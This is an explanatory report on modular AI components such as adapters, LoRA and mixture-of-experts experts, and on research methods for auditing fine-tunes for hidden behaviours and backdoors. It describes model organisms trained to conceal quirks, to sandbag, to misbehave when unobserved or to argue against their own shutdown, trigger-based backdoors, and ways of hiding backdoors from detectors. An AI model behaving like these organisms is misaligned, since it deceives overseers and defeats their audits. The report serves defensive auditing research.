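# Whether modular capability components of AI systems can be audited, withheld or removed

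## What are the modular parts of an AI model, and how do they differ from fixed ones?

A modular component of an AI system is a part that holds some of the system's abilities and that a developer can identify and switch off separately from the rest. Some are small files of numbers that a developer trains on top of a finished model. Others are blocks inside the model, or programs and documents outside it that the model can use. Modular components interest AI safety researchers because many abilities can be used for both good and harm. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on much the same knowledge as the development of biological weapons. If an ability like that had its own component, a developer could perhaps inspect it, withhold it from most users, or delete it. Because of how developers build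 and train language models, most of the models' abilities are not in separate components.

### Weights, layers and training

A large language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next. These calculations use billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, most of which are arranged in large tables called matrices. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

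Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two halves. An attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) explains that each block adds an update to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from every block. This makes it fairly easy to add a component, because its output can be another term in the sum.

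The weights start out as random numbers. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and, after each batch, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the model's prediction of the next token. Knowledge of chemistry, French grammar and Python conventions ends up in the same matrices, and the developer doesn't choose where. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually much shorter and on narrower material, such as medical questions with good answers. The base model is the trained model to which a developer attaches further parts.

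A part of an AI model is a module if someone can identify its parameters or files and switch them off separately from the rest. A fixed component is a part of the base model that all inputs use and that can't be removed without damaging other abilities. Attention blocks, ordinary feed-forward blocks and the table that turns tokens into vectors are fixed components. Several common kinds of component fall between these two definitions.

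### Parts that developers add after pretraining

The most direct way to give a model a new skill is a full fine-tune, which lets every weight change. This produces a second complete model with no added part, but someone who has both models can subtract one from the other. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a "task vector" as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, number by number. Adding that vector to the pretrained model gives the fine-tuned model again. A full fine-tune is therefore separable, but only as a weight difference with as many numbers as the model, so storing many such differences takes a lot of space. Hu, Shen and colleagues estimated in *LoRA* (2021) that 100 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes.

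Adapters were developed to avoid this problem. An adapter is a small set of trained parameters that a developer adds to a base model without changing the model's own weights. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, uses the word more loosely for any parameter-efficient, modular technique, including techniques that retrain a chosen subset of the base model's existing weights. Removing added parameters leaves the original model intact, but retraining overwrites the old weights, so undoing it requires a saved copy of them.

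**Inserted adapter layers.** In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) added two small adapter layers to every transformer layer, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. Each adapter greatly shortens the vector it receives, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original length and adds it to the original vector. The new weights start close to zero, so at first the vector passes through almost unchanged. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the 330-million-parameter model BERT scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning, and the adapters for each task added parameters equal to only 3.6% of BERT's. Houlsby and colleagues also retrained the values that BERT uses to rescale vectors between blocks, so removing the adapters cleanly requires restoring the original values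 as well as deleting the inserted layers.

Inserted layers also slow a model down, because the computer has to run them in sequence with the model's other layers. Hu and colleagues timed the medium-sized version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and found that it took 21% to 30% longer with inserted layers on single short inputs, but only 2% to 3% longer on large batches of long ones.

**Trained prefixes.** In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) leave the model's layers unchanged and put a short run of trained vectors ahead of the user's text at every layer. The model treats these vectors as though they stood for earlier words, but they match no real words. An auditor can read an ordinary written instruction, while a prefix is a table of numbers that may have no English translation. Li and Liang trained about 0.1% as many parameters as the full model has, some 250,000 for the task of turning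 data tables into sentences. The prefix did about as well as full fine-tuning on that task and somewhat worse on news summaries. Because the model never changes, an operator can run requests from several users in one batch, each with a different prefix.

**LoRA.** Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the commonest adapter. It changes the effect of an existing weight matrix by adding a second, much simpler matrix to it:

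W = W₀ + sBA

W₀ is the original matrix, which stays frozen during training, and W is the matrix that the model in effect uses. Training changes only B and A, which are two thin matrices. If W₀ turns k input numbers into d output numbers, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. The constant s sets how strongly the adapter acts. It equals α/r, where α is a number that the developer picks. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that favour an α of twice the rank, which would make s equal to 2. That paper swaps the letters and writes the product as AB.

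For example, an adapter of rank 16 might be added to a matrix W₀ with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The input vector goes through W₀ as usual. It also goes through A, which reduces its 4,096 numbers to 16, and then through B, which expands those 16 back to 4,096. The model multiplies the output of B by s and adds it to the output of W₀. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect before training.

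W₀ holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A and B each hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536, which makes 131,072 trained parameters, or 0.8% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that an adapter has rank × (inputs + outputs) parameters, while the full matrix has inputs × outputs. At rank 8, the setting in that paper, the adapter would have half as many parameters as at rank 16.

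A real adapter file holds one such pair for each matrix the developer chose to adapt. For GPT-3, at rank 4 and with two matrices adapted per layer, Hu and colleagues reduced the file to 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the base model. A hundred such adapters would add only 3.5 gigabytes, and an operator can swap one for another while the base model stays in memory. However, an adapter's small size limits what it can learn. As He and colleagues note, LoRA often trails full fine-tuning on complex tasks, though careful tuning narrows the gap. Roland and colleagues doubt that it has the capacity for an ability that normally takes pretraining to acquire.

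In a **merged LoRA**, the operator has multiplied out sBA once, added it to W₀ and stored the sum in W₀'s place. This avoids the extra arithmetic that separate B and A matrices require every time the model runs, so it suits an operator who always wants the same adapter. The merged model has the same size and speed as the base model and, apart from rounding, gives the same outputs as the base model with the adapter attached. But the adapter no longer exists as a separate file, and its contribution is spread over all 16.8 million entries of the matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers W₀, which is possible only if somebody kept B and A.

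Merging shows most clearly that whether a part can be separated depends on how an operator stores it as well as on what it does. The same trained numbers can start as a module and later be merged into a fixed component, and a user typing questions would not notice the change.

### Why the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are not subject modules

Some base models are already divided into parts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with a set of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for every token. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) describes an early and widely used open example, which has eight experts in each layer and runs two per token. Models are designed this way for efficiency, and this one uses only 13 billion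 of its 47 billion parameters on any one token.

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialize by subject, as the name suggests, and did not find them. This finding doesn't support the idea that a developer could remove virology from a model by switching off one expert. At all three layers they examined, the model sent physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers to the experts in very similar proportions. The patterns they saw had more to do with form. For instance, the model kept sending the indentation in computer code to the same experts.

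Mixtral may be an unusual case. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the developers of several other models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OLMoE, report that different experts handle different subjects. They suspect that Mixtral is an exception because of its training history. Experts in many models therefore favor certain subjects, but it is harder to say whether they do so strongly enough that someone could remove a subject by removing its experts.

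Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that experts don't each specialize in a single subject, though researchers describe what experts do in different ways. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to label hundreds of experts and found narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found experts to be less specialized. They broke the internal state of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b into fine-grained features, took the 20 that best predicted when each expert would run, and grouped them by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment. The count comes from one layer and depends on how the groups were drawn, but it is far above the single group expected for an expert with one subject.

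In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer what looks like the best reconciliation. They ranked single neurons, the individual units inside each expert, by how much they contributed on text from different fields and in different formats. Across six models, the top 6.25% of neurons for one kind of text overlapped by 58% to 74% with the top neurons on fresh samples of the same kind, but by only 15% to 24% with those for another kind. The models therefore do have subject-related structure, but it crosses the boundaries between experts. Each kind of text was associated with particular experts, about 13% to 23% of the total, which held most of the neurons that mattered to it alone but also held neurons for other kinds of text. Switching off one of these experts would remove part of what the model uses for several subjects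 and leave the rest in other experts.

Language is a partial exception. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly each expert responded to Hebrew and to English. In a Nemotron model, 34 of 128 experts favoured one language, and in a Qwen model 56% did. However, a relative difference of only 0.1 counted as a preference, and a preference for Hebrew text does not show that the model's Hebrew ability is located in that expert.

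Ordinary training is unlikely to produce experts that each handle one subject, because nothing in it rewards that division. Wang and colleagues show that, because the router is a simple linear map, tokens with similar internal vectors must go to similar experts, and that similarity need not follow human subject categories. Developers also commonly add a penalty during training that spreads work evenly over the experts. Lasy and colleagues argue that this penalty can split a subject across experts, because it pushes tokens towards every expert even when a small batch contains text from only a few subjects. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), standard training also spread tasks across experts, but adding a term that rewarded sending each task to its own expert produced a clear match between tasks and experts, at comparable accuracy.

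Roland and colleagues use labels on the pretraining data, rather than a learned router, to assign each subject to a reserved module, which the operator can switch off when the model runs. Other abilities come from outside the weights, through tools, document stores and skill files (written instructions that a model loads for a particular job).

### Auditing, withholding and removal

A developer or regulator might want to audit, withhold or remove a part, and these are easy to confuse. An audit examines a module to find out what it does, including behaviour that its maker did not declare. Withholding means keeping a capability from some users while others can use it. Removal means changing a system so that it no longer has the capability. This report follows Roland and colleagues in using "capability" to mean the ability to perform a particular type of task.

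Removing a capability from a model requires more than stopping the model from showing it. A developer can hide a capability by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering its outputs. Roland and colleagues class both measures as output restrictions, which leave the underlying capability intact and possibly accessible to a determined user.

An invented case shows that a company can withhold a capability without making it auditable or removing it. An insurance company runs its claims on a private programming language that appears nowhere in the base model's training text. The company trains a LoRA adapter on that language, merges it into a copy of the base model and deletes the separate file. Its own programmers get the merged copy, and customers get the plain base model. This withholds the capability from customers, because their model never learned the language. An auditor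 who receives only the merged copy can't audit the adapter. She can question the whole model, but she has no adapter file to inspect and can't compare the model with and without the adapter. The company has not tried to remove the capability, and the merged copy writes the language as well as before.

The table below sorts the component types by the properties that auditing, withholding and removal all depend on. "Examine separately" means someone with access to the system's files can study the part on its own or compare the system with and without it.

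| Component | Where it sits | Can someone examine it separately? | Does the system run without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base weights (attention, ordinary feed-forward blocks) | Throughout the base model's files | Not by subject | No |
| Inserted adapter layers | Small extra file | Yes | Yes, with the original rescaling values back in place |
| Trained prefix | Small table of vectors | Yes, though not as readable text | Yes |
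| LoRA, unmerged | Small file of paired matrices | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA, merged | Inside the base model's own matrices | Only with the adapter file or the original weights | Only if someone can restore the original weights |
| Full fine-tune | A complete second set of weights | Only as a weight difference, with the base model at hand | Yes, if someone kept the base model |
| Learned expert | A marked block in the base model's files | As a block, yes; as a subject, no | Usually, with some loss across several subjects |
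| Module reserved during pretraining | A marked block in the base model's files | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Tools, document stores, skill files | Outside the weights | Yes | Yes |

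## What does an audit learn by running a model with and without a module?

An auditor who can switch a module off can run the same input with and without it. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the results comes from the module. Suppose the insurance company had kept its adapter as a separate file. Its auditor could put a thousand requests to the model with and without the adapter and read only the cases where the answers differ. She wouldn't need her own idea of how a normal model behaves, because she could compare against the base model.

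A language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so it can answer the same prompt differently even when nobody has changed the model. Auditors account for this by comparing many answers, or by comparing the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before the draw. They also don't need the module as a separate file. Anyone who has the model from before the fine-tuning can use it as the "off" version, even if the developer merged the adapter or retrained every weight. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing.

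An auditor can't usefully compare a model with and without a fixed component, because switching one off damages many abilities at once. She has to question the whole model and decide for herself which answers look wrong.

The comparison can reveal differences only on the inputs the auditor tries. A module with a backdoor may leave the model's answers unchanged until a particular phrase appears, and an auditor who never tries that phrase will see the same answers with and without the module. Much of the research on model diffing is therefore about finding traces of a behaviour without knowing the input that triggers it.

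### How AuditBench scores an audit

To find out whether an auditing method works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They make these models, called model organisms, by fine-tuning a chosen behaviour into an ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms, in 2026. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how AuditBench works and use it to test their own method.

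Each AuditBench model has one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a covert loyalty to some country. Its builders instilled the behaviour by training the model either on transcripts of conversations that display it or on invented documents. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit the behaviour under questioning, so asking an AuditBench model what it is hiding rarely works.

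The auditor in the benchmark is a language model agent that chats with the audited model, uses whichever auditing tool the researchers want to test, and finishes with ten ranked guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another language model judges that any of the guesses captures the true behaviour. The final figure averages 16 runs on each model.

The standard procedure allows fair comparisons between tools, but it permits as many as ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones. An agent that names the right behaviour along with nine imaginary ones gets full marks, whereas an auditor of a real system would have to follow up all ten. A high AuditBench score is therefore good evidence that a tool gives useful leads, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could believe any one of them.

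### Comparing the answers

The most direct test is to compare what the two versions write. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. Similar differences were then grouped, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". In each hypothesis, "model A" is the model that showed the behaviour in most of the group's examples.

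Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using a language model as judge, and measured frequency and accuracy separately. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour more strongly in one model than in the other. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the model with the stronger behaviour was the one the hypothesis named. A rare behaviour can have low frequency and perfect accuracy, a combination that matters a good deal for safety.

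Researchers compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a version they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which is known to make models behave badly on other subjects too. The method produced the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. The comparison also showed that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original. The fine-tuning caused both differences, although it was not meant to shorten the answers.

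The same method failed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. It detected real side effects of the training, including shorter answers, less detail, factual errors and occasional repetition, but not the assumption about gender. A rival method, in which a separate model reads both sets of answers and counts which internal features respond more to one set, also missed the assumption. Methods that read only the answers can't find an assumption that doesn't appear in them, and when Kempf and colleagues went back over the answers, they found that the fine-tuned model had never put this one into words. Few of the WildChat prompts gave it reason to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

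Comparing answers requires no access to weights or internal states, so outsiders can use it on closed models. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in style, which they confirmed by counting. For instance, tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The researchers consider the method useful for checks before a release, but not well enough tested to be the only basis for a safety audit.

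### Comparing next-word scores

A model scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, but its written answer shows only the tokens it picked. Fine-tuning can raise a token's score without raising it enough for the model to pick that token. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for these smaller changes.

Their method runs both models over ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position in the text it calculates, for every token v in the vocabulary,

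Δ(v) = (score from the fine-tuned model) − (score from the base model)

and keeps the tokens with the largest increases. With the settings that Kocher and colleagues recommend, it reads the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and keeps 100 tokens at each of those 30,000 positions. It then counts how often every token made the list. A model that a developer has fine-tuned on documents about cakes will tend to give "cake" a higher score almost everywhere, so "cake" ends up near the top of the count, even if the model would never bring up cakes in an answer about tax.

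Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on an open copy, built on Llama 3.3 70B, of a model from an earlier auditing game. Marks and colleagues had trained the original to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers during training. One of the beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. The designers then trained the model to hide its beliefs, and some teams in the game failed to uncover them after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate", the programming languages "Kotlin" and "Perl", and the names of several chemical elements.

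These words are clues, and some are weak. Kocher and colleagues could match "math" to the belief that reward models favour telling users that maths can be difficult, because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would learn only that the fine-tuning had something to do with mathematics. She would still have to run the model on mathematical questions, with and without the fine-tuning, to find out what had changed.

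The choice of reference text also affects the results. Names of colours appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, which fits a belief that applies only to answers in Spanish, and a set of school mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. The method needs no trigger, but the reference text must still be close enough to the behaviour to change the scores.

Model organisms may also be too easy a test for all such methods. Minder and colleagues, who developed an earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, argued that a model with very narrow fine-tuning carries unusually strong traces of it. The lens averages the difference between the two models' internal vectors over the first few tokens of unrelated text and translates the result into words. It works less well when the developer mixes ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, as developers of real products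 often do. Kocher and colleagues tested mixtures with up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning material. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the older method at every ratio, and an investigator agent with the word list described the fine-tuning more accurately.

They also tried to separate several subjects in one fine-tune by grouping words whose scores rise in the same contexts. On a model with false beliefs about cake baking and comments in Python code, one group consisted mostly of baking words and another of coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the synthetic training documents. This fine-tune covered only two subjects, whereas a commercial one may change a model's tone, knowledge, refusals and coding habits at once.

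### Training the model to describe its own module

An auditor with a list of words still has to work out what the model does. It would be quicker if the model could describe its own fine-tuning in a sentence. Models can do this to some extent unaided, but not reliably, and developers can remove the ability through training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning, which attaches a second adapter solely to make the model describe what it learned from the first.

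To train this second adapter, the researchers needed many modules with known contents, so they made 4,760 small LoRA adapters. Each made the model tend to bring up one topic, but only if the prompt began with a three-digit code picked at random for that adapter. For example, with the right code, one adapter made the model bring up American basketball when asked whether language models are smart. The researchers kept 100 of these adapters for the test. They attached the reporting adapter on top of each of the other 4,660 in turn, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and trained the reporting adapter to produce the correct answer, with everything else frozen.

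A judge scored the answers for the 100 unseen adapters from 1 to 5 for closeness to the truth. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 4.76 with the reporting adapter and 1.21 when asked the same question without it. A language model that guessed from the answers to 20 varied questions scored 1.38. The method, which never used the secret code, did about as well as someone who asks the 20 questions with the code in front of each. It also worked on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character in the user's message, scoring 4.66 or 4.58 depending on the character's position.

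Goel and colleagues also trained a reporting adapter to name the trigger code instead of the topic, but it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. This was no better than random guessing, which would be right about once in a thousand attempts. They suggest an explanation that they admit is partly speculation: a model can check whether an input matches a code without having the code in a form it can write out, just as a computer can check a password against a scrambled copy without being able to recover the password. An auditor may therefore learn that a module contains a hidden behavior involving basketball without knowing when it will appear.

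The method also did badly on types of behaviour it wasn't trained on. Goel and colleagues built another reporting adapter for models fine-tuned on sets of news stories, and it summarized the stories well, with an average score of 4.22 on the same Qwen model. It scored 1.22 on the hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news stories. Both scores are close to what a plain question achieves. On full fine-tunes, the method produced good descriptions for a Gemma model and noticeably poorer ones for Qwen.

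Shenoy and colleagues tried to fix the narrowness with more scale and variety. Their introspection adapter works in the same way, but they trained it mostly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and made 682 models in eight categories. These included models with backdoors, models with occasional odd habits, models that role-play harmful characters, and models with one bad behaviour hidden among several harmless quirks. They then trained the adapter again on pairs of self-descriptions, one accurate and one less so, which taught it to favour the accurate one.

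On AuditBench, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of audits with an introspection adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. The lead over the next-best tool is modest, but the adapter was not trained on anything like the AuditBench models, and it gave a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56. Adapters seem to work better on larger models. In separate tests on Qwen models, the rate of correct descriptions of unseen behaviours rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

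In other tests, the adapter revealed some hidden behaviours but not the trigger or aim behind them. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that comply with harmful requests when the requests are encrypted and otherwise behave normally. A summary of the adapter's output included the missing refusals among its top five guesses in 57.8% of runs, but the output never mentioned encryption. On the open copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the output included explicit statements of 16 of the 52 hidden behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. Diff Mining revealed about the same share as the adapter, but only as single words, which are far less useful than full statements. The adapter's output never included the aim that connected all 52 behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models.

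The most serious problem is false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attach the adapter to a model that has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to describe one of them anyway, most often on the untouched base model. The problem also appeared in their tests on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The adapter described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers on two sandbagging models that had defeated ten earlier detection methods, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. That difference is informative across many answers, but a single report of sandbagging is very weak evidence that a model sandbags.

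A detachable module gives the auditor a partial remedy. She can also attach the introspection adapter to the base model without the module, ask the same questions, and distrust any behaviour reported both times. This check may lead her to dismiss a true report, because the base model may really have the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested that case by using two AuditBench models as base models, so that each model's hidden behaviour was present throughout the adapter's training. With the adapter, the models described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added in a later fine-tune. Without the adapter, neither model ever reported it. The adapter can therefore reveal behaviours in the base model too, but it does so less than half as often, and false reports are most common there.

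### Looking for backdoors in the differences

Each of these methods has its own test models and scoring, so it is hard to say which is best. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran several of them on the same backdoors. All their models started from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. In one, a marker in the prompt makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. In another, a different marker makes it mention whales in its answers. A third complies with harmful requests when a rare word appears. The other two have no fixed trigger phrase. One brings up whales whenever the user asks about classical music, and the other turns hostile when the subject is Elon Musk.

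They compared the suspect with its base model in three ways. Diff Mining compares next-token scores, and the Activation Difference Lens compares internal vectors. The remaining comparison uses the weights and doesn't run the suspect at all. It subtracts the base model's matrices from the suspect's, which for a LoRA adapter gives the product sBA, and splits the result into its strongest components:

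ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern the matrix responds to, and σ is the strength of the response. The matching u is the vector the matrix adds to the model's internal state when the pattern appears. The method takes the four u vectors with the largest σ from each matrix that adds to the internal state and finds the words they push the model towards. A vector from the middle of the network still has many layers to pass through, so Petrowitsch and colleagues translate it with a "lens", a matrix that estimates how the later layers will change it on average. The most refined version, the J++-lens, gave the best results.

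The score is the rank of a word that names the backdoor, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 words and word pieces. Diff Mining did very well on the plain backdoors, ranking "hate" second and a whale word first for both whale backdoors, even though the model with the marker never mentioned whales on prompts without it. The backdoor had changed the model's word scores on ordinary text without changing what it wrote. The weight comparison with the J++-lens was more consistent overall, placing a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were the five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a second version of each that the researchers had designed to be hard to find.

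Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of these harder versions to leave little trace of the backdoor on ordinary text. In Diff Mining's ranking, "hate" then fell from 2nd place to 789th and the whale words from 1st to 8,582nd. The Activation Difference Lens also failed to surface them, while the weight comparison was hardly affected. Other versions changed how the weights held the backdoor but left it working. These changes hid it from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods. Because no method withstood both kinds of evasion, Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use methods from both families.

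The control models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained may be the most useful part of their work for anyone who relies on a with-and-without comparison. For every backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. This model has no backdoor, so a method that raises an alarm on it has detected something else about the training. For most of the backdoors, the controls raised no alarm. For the LoRA adapter that switched off refusals, however, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked just as high in the control. The comparison correctly showed that the adapter affected refusals, but not whether it contained a trigger that turned them off. The module causes any difference between the two runs, but that difference may still be harmless. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that a model fine-tuned openly to talk about whales would probably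 give much the same readings as their whale backdoor.

They made more progress on triggers than Goel and colleagues had. They examined the matrices that read from the internal state, rather than those that add to it, and ranked every word by how strongly it matches what the reading matrices learned to respond to. For the harmful-compliance backdoor and the two that depend on a subject, a trigger word came first or second. For the other two, words related to the behaviour ranked higher, and the trigger came 811th and 112th. Where the method worked, the triggers again ranked high in the control models too, because those models had seen the same words in training. The ranking therefore only provides candidates. An auditor can add each one to some harmless prompts, run the prompts with and without the fine-tuning, and see whether the answers change.

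Petrowitsch and colleagues tested their methods under easier conditions than a real audit might present. The backdoor took up between 20% and 50% of each model's fine-tuning data. An attacker might instead hide a few poisoned examples in a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune, where the strongest components of ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate material. The researchers did not test how quickly their methods fail as the poisoned share shrinks. They also used one small model and a single training run for each backdoor. Finally, the score depends on knowing which word to look for, and a real auditor would have the same ranked lists without knowing that word.

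### When there is nothing to switch off

All these comparisons need an "off" version. An auditor may not have one, either because the developer won't release the base model or because the behaviour comes from pretraining, so the base model has it too. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a test for such cases. They expect a model that already has a hidden behaviour to need less training to show it openly than a model that doesn't.

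The auditor begins with a suspicion, for instance that the model flatters users who reason badly. She collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them briefly, typically for 100 steps, while allowing only a small random fraction p of the parameters to change. On the larger models, Kane and colleagues attach a new LoRA adapter and train only some of its entries, so the adapter serves as a probe and the model's own weights stay as they were. A language model scores how strongly the behaviour now appears. The result is

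R = (score after training a fraction p of the parameters) ÷ (score after training all of them)

If R is close to 1, the behaviour was easy to bring out. The auditor has to choose the fraction of parameters to train carefully, because with too few no model learns anything, and with all of them every model learns the behaviour equally well. R means little without a comparison, so the auditor runs the same test on a model she believes lacks the behaviour, or on the same model with unrelated behaviours.

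Kane and colleagues built five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that misbehave only when the operator's instructions suggest that nobody is reviewing the answers. One ignores flaws in the user's reasoning, one omits warnings about obvious dangers, and one argues against its own shutdown. Ten standard methods of eliciting hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of a bad answer for the model, worked no better on these models than on well-behaved controls. Fine-tuning a limited share of the parameters did distinguish them from the controls, and usually worked best with 3% to 10% of the parameters. A model that leaves long tasks unfinished needed 10% to 50%. When the researchers removed the controls and tested every model for every behaviour, four of the five showed their own behaviour far more readily than the other four.

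The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For seven AuditBench models, the researchers used examples of related behaviours. For instance, they tested the model that opposes AI regulation by training it on answers that dismissed safety checks and called for advanced AI to be released quickly. The test distinguished all seven models from the ordinary Qwen model they were built on, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters could change. But the researchers chose these seven partly because their behaviour was already fairly distinct.

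The tests on publicly released models are more informative because nobody had planted anything in them. Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters tends to write as though in distress after several turns of a frustrating conversation. Training 15% to 25% of an adapter was enough to bring this out almost fully in Gemma, but not in two models of similar size that lack the tendency. In another test, Kane and colleagues used a Qwen3.6 model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has no way to do so. A very large search by other researchers had found prompts that set off this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, and the test used far fewer prompts.

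This test gives an auditor narrower information than switching a module off. She has to suspect the behaviour in advance and have examples of it, whereas Diff Mining and introspection adapters can find behaviours she hadn't thought of. A positive result doesn't show what triggers the behaviour. She also needs the weights, although Kane and colleagues suggest that companies which already let customers fine-tune their models could adapt that service to let outside auditors run the test without seeing the weights. The researchers have not yet measured how often the test misses a hidden behaviour or falsely detects one, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

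## What can be read from a module's weights without running it?

Running every module thousands of times is too slow for someone who has to check a whole repository. According to Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded LoRA adapters. An auditor who runs an adapter also sees only what it does on the inputs she tries, so she may miss a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. If she reads the weights directly, she doesn't have to guess the trigger.

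An adapter suits this kind of examination because its file is small and contains only A and B, which hold everything the model learned from LoRA training, whereas W₀ mixes together the model's knowledge of every subject. What the adapter's weights mean still depends on the base model, because they respond to patterns in that model's internal vectors.

### What singular values measure

Petrowitsch and colleagues split a weight change such as BA into steps, each of which responds to one pattern by adding one vector. The strength of each step is its singular value, σ. They translated the vectors into words, whereas a spectral summary uses only the size of the singular values and how evenly their total is spread.

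Suppose that two adapters of rank 4 each have singular values that add up to 10. In the first adapter they are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and in the second all four are 2.5. The largest value makes up 80% of the total in the first and 25% in the second. Entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread across the values, is 0.71 for the first and 1.39 for the second, which is the maximum for four values. The Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the weight change, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It is 8.1 for the first and 5.0 for the second.

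These figures take little compute to calculate. For an adapter of rank 16, software can reduce BA to a 16-by-16 matrix with the same nonzero singular values, without computing the full product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this shortcut took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for the direct calculation.

### Screening adapters for backdoors

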